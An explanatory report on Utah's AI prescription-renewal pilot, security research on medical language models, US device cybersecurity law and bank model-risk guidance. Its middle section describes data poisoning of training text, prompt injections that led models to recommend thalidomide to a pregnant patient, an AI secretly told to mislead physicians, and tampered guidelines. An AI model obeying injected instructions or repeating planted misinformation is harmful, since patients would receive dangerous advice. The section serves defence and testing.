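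5. The chatbot asks why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
6. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes her to a doctor.
7. In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews the recommendation. If the doctor approves it, the prescription goes to her pharmacy. In phase three it would usually go there directly.

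The first four steps guard against fraud and mix-ups. The medical judgment in steps 5 and 6 depends heavily on what the patient reports. If a blood test last month showed that her kidneys were failing, and she doesn't know or doesn't mention it, a Surescripts record will not reveal it. The doctor in step 7 might ask for recent results, but will otherwise judge from the same incomplete information as the AI.

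### What the 99% figure measured

In its application to the state, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study's data impressed the Department of Commerce.

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) covered 500 urgent-care video visits from March 2025, not prescription renewals. The most common conditions were sinusitis, flu and bronchitis. The AI interviewed each patient first. A clinician then received the AI's notes, saw the patient and wrote a separate set of notes. A language model from OpenAI compared the two sets and rated the treatment plans compatible in 496 of the 500 visits.

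"Compatible" was a loose standard. In one published example, the AI diagnosed a probable viral sore throat and proposed an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the patient for it. The language model counted the two plans as a match. The main diagnoses matched in only 81% of visits, although a doctor who reviewed the mismatches found that more than a third were the same diagnosis in different words.

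All the researchers own shares in Doctronic. They acknowledge that reading the AI's notes first may have influenced the clinicians, and that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy". They did not follow up with the patients to see who got better.

Even if the figure applied to renewals, a 1% disagreement rate would mean 1,000 disagreements per 100,000. Doctors who reviewed 5–10% of cases would see only 50 to 100 of those disagreements.

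Agreement, like accuracy, can also hide failures when the cases that matter are rare. If ten of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, software that approves them all will agree with a perfect doctor 99% of the time and catch none of the ten. To judge safety, the state needs to know the system's sensitivity, which here means the share of unsafe renewals it stops. The study did not measure this, and the pilot's published results do not include it. Doctronic could estimate it by testing the system on invented patients, each with a known reason to refuse the renewal, which would be quicker than waiting for enough real cases.

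### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | Agreed | 655 |
| | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
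| Pass to a doctor (280) | Agreed | 193 |
| | Thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first reviewer therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases, well short of 99%. Most of the disagreements were about unnecessary caution, which delays the patient but is unlikely to cause serious harm. The 65 renewals that the doctor would not approve without more information are more worrying, because in phase three most of them would go straight to the pharmacy.

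A second doctor reviewed those 65 cases and usually judged the renewal appropriate. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate for recommended renewals from 91% to 97%. This method favors the AI, because only the objections seem to have received a second opinion, and a second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 approvals. Even by this measure, about 22 of every 1,000 requests led to a recommendation that neither doctor would approve on the available information.

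Utah officials point out in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair standard for borderline decisions, and it suggests that many of the disagreements were matters of opinion. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered. They may also have had automation bias. The state has since started an independent review.

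No serious safety incident had come to the state's attention after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic analysed the disagreements and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor had to authorise every request, so the results reflect the AI and a doctor together. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

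Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The state said it was in no hurry for that change. Tuning would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary referral, but it might also approve renewals for some of the 193 whom the AI was right to refer. The phase-one results would then describe an earlier version of the system, and the agreement does not require Doctronic to repeat the phase after an update.

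### Unsafe output from the company's chatbot

In January 2026, outside security testers got Doctronic's chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. Doctronic and the state replied that the pilot uses a separate system with further safeguards. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, said that this system identifies the drug from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. The testers said they could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

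If ordinary code enforces these limits, as Pavelle says, they should hold whatever the chatbot writes. They would prevent a wrong drug or dose, but not necessarily the renewal of a drug the patient should stop taking. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" much less likely. An independent security test of the pilot system would be better evidence than the company's description of it.

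### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The signed agreement had provided for sharing performance results with the board.

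The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals, but reminded it that its role was advisory.

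The reply answers the demand for an immediate halt, since phase one is little riskier than an ordinary telehealth renewal, but not the board's objection to later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, focused on those phases in a letter of 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and urged the board to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence supports them. That evidence should show whether the AI misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies refills, or works worse for some groups of patients.

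The state's best argument for the pilot is that the alternatives also carry risks. Many doctors already approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent results, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, and the state cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to 125,000 US deaths a year. A renewal service could prevent only some of those deaths, because many people stop for other reasons, such as cost. The pilot should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise get, but it has no comparison group. Utah could create one by randomly offering some applicants the AI and others a prompt telehealth renewal, then phoning both groups later, as in the Penda study.

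### Whether the AI needs the full health record

Critics also objected that the AI does not see the patient's full medical record. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that the full record can contain test results, new diagnoses and allergies that pharmacy data lack, and that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

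- Doctronic could issue an AI renewal only after retrieving the patient's record or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined. The patient could still get the renewal.
- Nothing would change.

The office recommended the second option because it feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor. By one estimate, they make up about 22% of Utah adults, and they may need the service most. This concern is serious, but the free appointment in the first option would address much of it.

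The office's argument that a strict rule would add little safety is weaker. It reasoned this partly because doctors review every renewal in phase one, but that protection disappears as the pilot advances. It also reasoned that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant, according to the memorandum itself.

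The same document proposes stricter rules for several listed drugs. Flecainide would come off the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These rules target the risk better than a single requirement for everybody, and they would remain useful after doctors stopped checking each case. The state's later slides for the board list the removal of one drug, better access to records and clearer liability terms among the improvements.

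### The pilot in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, so either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state wanted more evidence before moving to the next phase. In July, the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Meanwhile, the state and the licensing board had set up a joint working group.

The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. It allows one extension of up to a year, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it granted one. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the pilots it covered.

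Utah approved other pilots before Doctronic's had finished. It allowed Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs, again with a doctor reviewing the first 250 requests. In October it added three more pilots, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that one covers first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because no clinician has already chosen the drug and no earlier course shows how the patient tolerates it. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep" when only refills were under discussion. By October the state had received about 40 further proposals. Doctronic's published results all came from a phase in which a doctor approved every prescription.

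## Corrupted data and hostile inputs: security tests of medical language models

Outside testers got Doctronic's chatbot to give dangerous advice, but one successful attempt does not show how often such attacks work or what would stop them. Researchers have tried to answer both questions for other language models by corrupting the text the models learn from, inserting hostile instructions into their inputs and planting false claims in the notes they read.

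### Poisoned training text

LLMs learn from more text than anyone can check, much of it from the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. They replaced a small share of its tokens, which are words or parts of words, with medical misinformation and compared the resulting models with ones trained on the clean text. Replacing only 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, made a model more likely to spread medical errors.

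The effect at that level was modest. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers, and TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. The poisoning presumably did not cause all of those errors, since a model trained on clean text also makes mistakes.

More worryingly, the corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to evaluate medical LLMs, so a hospital could not identify the clean model from these scores. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions, and a model can pick the right option but still write something false when it answers freely. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller dataset. The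 version tuned on corrupted data scored about the same on medical benchmarks as the clean version.

Alber and colleagues trained their models for the experiment, so no hospital uses them. NYU Langone, the hospital group where the lead researcher works, has described GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets of the attack, but the team only estimated what a similar attack on LLaMA 2 would take.

In the simulation, the team put the false text directly into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to publish it where developers' software collects text and get it past their filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much planted text gets through. They concluded that outsiders could get text into training data by adding it to web pages.

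Larger models may not be much safer from data poisoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models of four sizes and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. Roughly the same number of poisoned documents worked on all of them. The poisoned models learned only to produce gibberish in certain circumstances, so the experiment does not show that medical falsehoods could be planted as easily.

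### Checking answers against stored facts

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as the fact that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. The software picks out the relationships stated in an answer and flags the answer if it finds no match in the graph. Corrupting the LLM does not corrupt the graph. According to NYU Langone, the check works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

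The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, an average of sensitivity and PPV weighted towards the lower of the two, was 85.7%, which implies a PPV of about 80%. As with sepsis alerts, the PPV would fall if harmful content were rarer than in the test. If half of the test answers were harmful, the check would have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. In a clinic where one answer in 100 was harmful, it would then flag about 23 of every 100 answers, and 96% of the flags would be false.

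A knowledge graph also contains no information about the individual patient. The statement that metformin treats diabetes would pass even if the patient's kidneys were failing. A correct statement about a new drug might fail because nobody had added the drug to the graph yet.

### Hostile instructions in the input

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still try prompt injection. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks an LLM for treatment. They ran each one three times per model with an attack and three times without. In the attack runs, software secretly added text to the patient's message to steer the model towards a particular unsafe treatment.

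| | Unsafe advice under attack | Still unsafe at a later question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94%) | 75 of 108 (69%) |

Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe advice in 4 of 108 conversations. The last column slightly overstates the attack's lasting effect, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate advice in response to the later question in 10 of the 36 opioid conversations without an attack.

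The most dangerous scenario involved thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, and a pregnant patient with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend the drug in all three runs, while the other two models recommended it every time. In October 2025 the researchers refined the attack and tested the same scenario five times on each of three larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended it four times. Five runs per model are too few to estimate how often the attack succeeds, but they show that all three larger models were vulnerable.

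Newer models have replaced all six and may resist these attacks better, so the figures are a reason to test current models, not an estimate of how often they would fail. The results still matter to any clinic that uses the older models. Lee and colleagues chose the three small models because health services with little money commonly use models of that kind.

The 94% is how often the attack worked once the attacker had compromised something between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension. The experiment did not measure how often attackers get that far, so the 94% is also not the chance that a patient will get dangerous advice. No clinician reviewed the advice, although review might have helped less than one would hope. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), 225 physicians made harmful choices at 49% of the targeted decisions when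 the researchers had secretly told the AI to mislead them, compared with 2% when it was told to help.

If a model retrieves outside documents, such as web pages or clinical notes, an attacker can put hostile text in one of them without intercepting the patient's exchange with the model. For tools that work this way, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often more pressing than poisoned training data. That seems right, since the attacker only has to get an already trained model to read one document.

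### False claims in ordinary notes

Text can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. A study led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, and published in February 2026 tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false health claims. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the claims came from social media, 300 invented cases that physicians had checked, and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

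Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models were more susceptible to misinformation in discharge notes than on social media. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that they repeated myths from Reddit only 9% of the time. It adds that OpenAI's models were the least susceptible, while susceptibility rates for other models were as high as 63.6%.

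The team also presented each claim in ten versions that used faulty arguments, such as a slippery slope. Most of these versions made the models less likely to accept the claim, perhaps because the models had learned to associate such arguments with unreliable writing. That association helps on social media but not in a hospital, where a false statement is likely to be worded as soberly as the true ones around it.

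This weakness matters even without an attack, because a false statement in a note may be an honest mistake, such as a line a tired doctor copied from another patient's record. The study shows how often models accept false claims they encounter. A hospital would also need to know how often its own notes contain such claims and whether a doctor would catch them.

*AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media* lists ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen among the model families tested. Developers have released newer versions in several of these families, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it indefinitely. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, suggests that hospitals use the study's dataset to test each new generation.

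Models also have trouble recognising a tampered guideline. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tested models on genuine guidelines and altered versions, some of which omitted a drug warning or an allergy or gave a wrong dose. In 5,332 tests with such safety-related changes, the models chose the harmful version 56% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4.1 spotted 92.5% of invented citations and 98% of outdated versions, but it had no such advantage when the medical content had changed. Software that checks only for a real citation and a recent date would also miss changes to the medical content.

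An advertisement can influence a language model's treatment recommendations even when it is labelled as an advertisement. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

### Reminding the model to be careful

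A simple remedy is to add a reminder of a sentence or two telling the model to verify any request that conflicts with safety or refer it to a person. Another Mount Sinai team tested such reminders on 20 models whose parameters anyone can download. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes 601 cases in which the model received an unsafe instruction and had to choose among harmful and safe actions. Of these, 501 were variations on 50 invented templates and 100 came from a database of real patients.

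The reminders took almost no effort and cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, a reduction of about 39%. Of the 20 models, 19 improved. The researchers do not present either rate as an estimate of risk in a working hospital, where clinicians rarely give a model a list of options.

They also ran each case ten times under the same conditions. In about a fifth of these sets of ten runs, the model did not always give the same kind of answer, and some sets included both safe and harmful choices. A model that makes a harmful choice in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test. Hospitals should therefore repeat each security test many times, which costs little because no patient is involved.

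### What each defence can stop

No single defence covers all of these attacks. Suppose a hospital uses an LLM that reads referral letters, looks up guidelines and drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to approve.

The hospital could let the model retrieve guidelines only from a library that its own staff maintain, and check that nobody has altered the files. This would stop most tampered guidelines, but it would not protect against tampering in referral letters, which have to come from outside, or in the original training data, which the hospital did not choose. Fine-tuning data is easier to control because there is less of it and the hospital may have produced it.

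The developer can try to separate instructions from documents, for example by marking where a letter begins and ends and training the model to treat its contents only as information. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, prompt injection works because the model interprets input as instructions when it should treat it as data. Marking the letter makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, since the model still processes the instructions and the letter together as one text. Separation also does not help against a false claim about cold milk, because the claim is information rather than an instruction.

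Limiting what the model may do is more dependable, because ordinary code can enforce the limits. If the software can open only the current patient's record, a hostile letter cannot make it reveal a list of other patients. If it cannot send prescriptions, as with Penda's AI Consult, the worst it can do is draft a bad plan, though the doctor may still approve it. A tool that is not allowed to act also saves the doctor less time.

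A check against verified facts can catch some of those plans, whether they result from poisoning, injection or an accidental error. It will miss errors that depend on the patient. The hospital also has to decide who will handle the false alarms.

A hospital needs logs to find out what happened in an attack, although logging does not stop one. A useful log contains the model version, every document the model processed, its output and what the doctor did. If staff discover a hostile letter, they can use the log to find every patient whose plan drew on it. Penda had no log of acknowledged alerts when the infant died. Logs of changes to the model also matter because an insider can tamper with it, as happened at the investment firm Two Sigma.

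Lee and colleagues recommend combining several defences and having a red team attack the system to find its weaknesses before clinical use.

### What US law requires of connected devices

In December 2022 Congress added cybersecurity duties to medical device law, in the same act that allowed change control plans. A company now has three main duties when it asks the FDA to authorise a "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack.

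- **A plan for vulnerabilities.** The maker has to describe how it will find and deal with security flaws after the device goes on sale, including how outsiders can report them.
- **Patches.** The maker must design and maintain the device so that it is reasonably secure. It must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible.
- **A list of software components.** The list has to include commercial and open-source parts. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the list shows whether the device contains it.

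The duties apply to applications submitted since 29 March 2023. An older device is exempt until its maker changes it enough to need a new authorisation. Whether the duties cover an LLM offered as a service depends on who sells what, and for what purpose.

| Arrangement | Device cybersecurity duties |
|---|---|
| A company sells an FDA-authorised device that uses another firm's LLM over the internet | Apply to the device maker |
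| An AI company offers a general-purpose LLM without intending it for medical use | Do not apply |
| A company sells decision support that meets the four Cures Act criteria | Do not apply |
| A doctor pastes a case into a consumer chatbot | Do not apply |

Under the first arrangement, the device maker is responsible for the whole product, but only the LLM's supplier can retrain the model, and this law does not require it to. The supplier might also replace the model with a version that responds differently to hostile text. A careful device maker would therefore use its contract to require the supplier to give notice of changes and help with vulnerabilities.

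HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, separately requires an LLM company that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital to guard them against theft and unauthorised changes. It does not require the company to show that its model resists prompt injection.

The EU's AI Act has an article on robustness that covers deliberate attacks on high-risk systems. Lee and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that neither American nor European rules require makers to test medical LLMs against such attacks. Their claim is closer to the truth in the United States. FDA guidance asks makers of connected devices for penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, but the statute does not mention poisoned training text or hostile prompts.

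The surge in software flaws discovered in 2026 makes the duties to provide patches and component lists more valuable and harder to meet. Makers have to work out which of many new flaws affect their devices, and hospitals have to install the fixes on equipment that patients are using. The device rules give hospitals no right to a component list or a patch for exempt software.

Prompt injection is harder to patch than a conventional software flaw, which usually sits in a particular piece of code. Hostile text exploits how an LLM processes language, so an update may reduce the model's susceptibility without eliminating it. Conventional patches still help, because an attack like the one Lee and colleagues simulated begins with compromised software between the patient and the model.

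## How US banks are told to manage models: the 2026 model risk guidance

Unlike the FDA, US bank supervisors put the main duties on the institution that uses a model. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their main document on managing model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

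SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 both deal with model risk, the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output. SR 26-2 keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7 but is aimed at fewer banks and fewer kinds of software. Neither covers investment advisers such as Two Sigma.

### Which models need close attention

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", so banks may now stop treating some of their simpler tools as models.

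Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets offers personal loans and trains a machine-learning model on past loans to estimate the chance that an applicant will default within a year. This meets the guidance's definition of a model. A rule that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income does not, although it may turn away more people than the model does.

How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by portfolio size. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than other uses. A model that decides on $6 billion of personal loans is material on both grounds. If the bank used the same model only to choose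 who receives a brochure, it could reasonably call the model immaterial, list it, and watch for any change in its use.

The bank also has to consider the model's inherent risk, which increases with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the weakness of its data. Even an accurate model becomes risky when people misuse it. A bank that used its personal-loan model to approve small-business loans would have much the same problem as a hospital that used an adult warning score for children. The agencies recommend further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use in this way.

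Some risks are visible only when a bank looks at several models together. If the model that predicts loan defaults and the model that sets loss reserves rely on the same unemployment forecast, a forecast that is too low will make the bank lend too freely and reserve too little for losses. An inventory of models helps the bank find such links. It should include models still in development and hold enough information to show the risks of each model and of all of them combined.

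### Effective challenge

The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the skill to find faults, the independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank that others act on their findings. Challenge is not effective if, for example, the head of lending can ignore a validator's warning that the loan-default model was never tested in a recession.

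SR 26-2 adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank can therefore argue that it does not need a separate validation department. That is sensible for a bank with few models, but it makes independence harder for an examiner to check, because rigour is harder to see than a reporting line.

### Three parts of validation

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents that, the agencies suggest telling users about the model's limitations and controlling the risk, for example by restricting its use.

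**Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. A validator of the default model would ask why the developers chose those inputs and that period. The training data have a weakness because they cover only applicants whom earlier rules accepted, and the bank never learned whether the people it refused would have repaid. The validator would also look for label leakage, the fault that inflated the Epic Sepsis Model's results. For example, a count of calls from the collections department would predict default very well, but the bank makes those calls after the borrower has fallen behind.

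A theory of why borrowers default may not explain a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. For such models, the agencies accept other evidence, including measures of how each input affects the output and comparisons with other models. If a simple regression predicts defaults almost as well, the bank may prefer the regression, partly because the bank has to tell refused applicants why it refused them.

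**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's predictions with what happened. The bank should set performance thresholds and consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if results stay outside them. The agencies do not specify the thresholds, so a bank could set them too loosely.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis of a one-year default model takes at least a year, so banks also track measures that are available sooner.

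### The population stability index

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which shows how far the mix of scores has moved since the bank built the model. SR 26-2 does not mention it, but it suits this kind of monitoring. The bank divides borrowers into score bands, compares each band's actual share with its expected share, and adds up the results:

PSI = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

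Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors have the same sign, so the index increases whether a band's share grows or shrinks. Suppose the bank's borrowers have shifted towards the high-risk band.

| Predicted risk | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

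By custom, banks treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift, so this PSI of about 0.06 would trigger no warning. But if the model correctly predicts default rates of 1%, 4% and 10% in the three bands, the shift raises expected defaults per 10,000 borrowers from 370 to 460, an increase of almost a quarter.

The index can also give a false alarm. With ten bands and only 100 new borrowers, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09. A bank with few loans needs fewer bands or a longer period between checks.

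A more serious limitation is that the PSI uses only scores, so it cannot detect a change in the link between score and outcome. For example, if the share of borrowers in each band stayed exactly as expected, the PSI would be zero even if borrowers in every band had taken on other debts that do not appear in their credit files.

| Predicted risk | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
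|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 50 (1%) | 100 (2%) |
| Medium | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 180 (6%) |
| High | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 240 (12%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 | 520 |

The PSI is zero, yet the bank has 41% more defaults than it predicted. AUROC might also change little, since the high-risk band still has the most defaults. The bank can detect the calibration failure only by comparing predicted and actual defaults. To avoid waiting a full year for that comparison, it could track an early sign such as missed first payments.

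The agencies list overlays among the possible responses. As an overlay, the bank could add one percentage point to each prediction in the low-risk band and two points in the others. That would correct the average prediction while the bank rebuilds the model, but the bank still wouldn't know which borrowers have the hidden debts.

### Models from vendors

A bank that buys a model to predict loan defaults may not receive the code, the training data or the method. The agencies still recommend that the bank or an outside reviewer validate the model, learn how the vendor developed it, and monitor its results. The bank could run the model on its own past loans and compare the predictions with the actual defaults. It should also document and justify any customisation.

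A hospital needs to do much the same before it turns on a sepsis alert. But vendor secrecy limits what any buyer can check. Tests on past loans can show that a model ranked borrowers well, but they may not reveal an assumption that will fail in the next recession.

### The JPMorgan spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which managed as much as $350 billion, made the trades. One limit on the office's positions used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 20. In January 2012, as the losses were becoming apparent, the bank replaced the office's VaR model.

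The new model contained an arithmetic mistake. A spreadsheet was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. As Forensic Legibility recounts from the bank's own investigation, it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the two calculations would give:

- Intended: (2.2 − 2.0) / 2.1 = 9.5%
- Actual: (2.2 − 2.0) / 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement looked half as large as it was, and so did volatility, which measures how much rates fluctuate. VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, so the mistake could halve the VaR of any position it affected and let the traders hold about twice as much before reaching the same limit.

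A validator could have caught this by recalculating a single figure by hand. Running both models side by side could also have helped the bank find out why the new figures were lower. The advocacy group Demos describes several months of parallel running as best practice and reports that the bank skipped it. Outcomes analysis would have taken longer. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses should exceed a correct VaR of this kind on about three of 60 trading days, and a halved one on about 12.

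The bank also had poor arrangements for challenging the model. According to Insider Monkey's *A 3,000 Word, 48-Point Analysis Of The Whale Trade Investigation*, the analyst who wrote it worked for the traders, was under pressure to finish it and had never built a VaR model. None of this broke the bank's rules. The model also depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day, but the bank still formally approved it. Forensic Legibility points out that the unit that requested the new model was the one whose risk it would measure.

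SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months by then, so good guidance did not prevent the failure. Changing the reporting lines had not helped either. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the unit's senior risk officer at first answered to the executive who also ran its trading. In 2009, after pressure from regulators, the bank made him report to its chief risk officer instead. Asked whether this had made a difference, he replied, "Not really." His answer supports the agencies' newer view that structure does not guarantee rigour, but it does not show that structure is unimportant, since the risk staff still felt that they answered to the unit's managers.

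A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. The portfolio breached every risk limit the subcommittee examined, and staff responded by disputing the measures. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the subcommittee that a breach was supposed to start a conversation, not to force traders to sell. The subcommittee concluded that the existing measures could have limited the losses if the bank had acted on them.

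The spreadsheet also shows how a bank could misread the new definition of a model. SR 26-2 exempts simple spreadsheet arithmetic, but it would clearly cover a VaR model, including the spreadsheet inside it. A bank that notices only the exemption might overlook the division that feeds a far more complex calculation.

### What the agencies relaxed

SR 26-2 differs from its predecessor in three main ways.

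The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, reasoning that smaller banks usually have controls suited to their size. It may still apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate their models every year. Randall (2026), in *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants to further reduce oversight of smaller institutions.

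**Enforcement.** Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. If the $80 billion bank never validated its default model, an examiner could not object just because SR 26-2 recommends validation. The examiner would have to show that lending $6 billion on an unvalidated model was unsafe.

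**Generative and agentic AI.** The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI, such as an LLM, produces text or other content, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including the default model.

The agencies attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that practices that work for one bank may not suit another with different risks. There is a good case for this, because a small bank that spends money validating a trivial model has less to spend on validating a model that could ruin it. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, so examiners and banks have fewer old instructions to reconcile.

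The second change is harder to defend. Validation is meant to find errors before they cause losses, but it may be easiest to prove that a practice is unsafe after a loss has occurred. The limit on criticism also coincides with other policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop those policies, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

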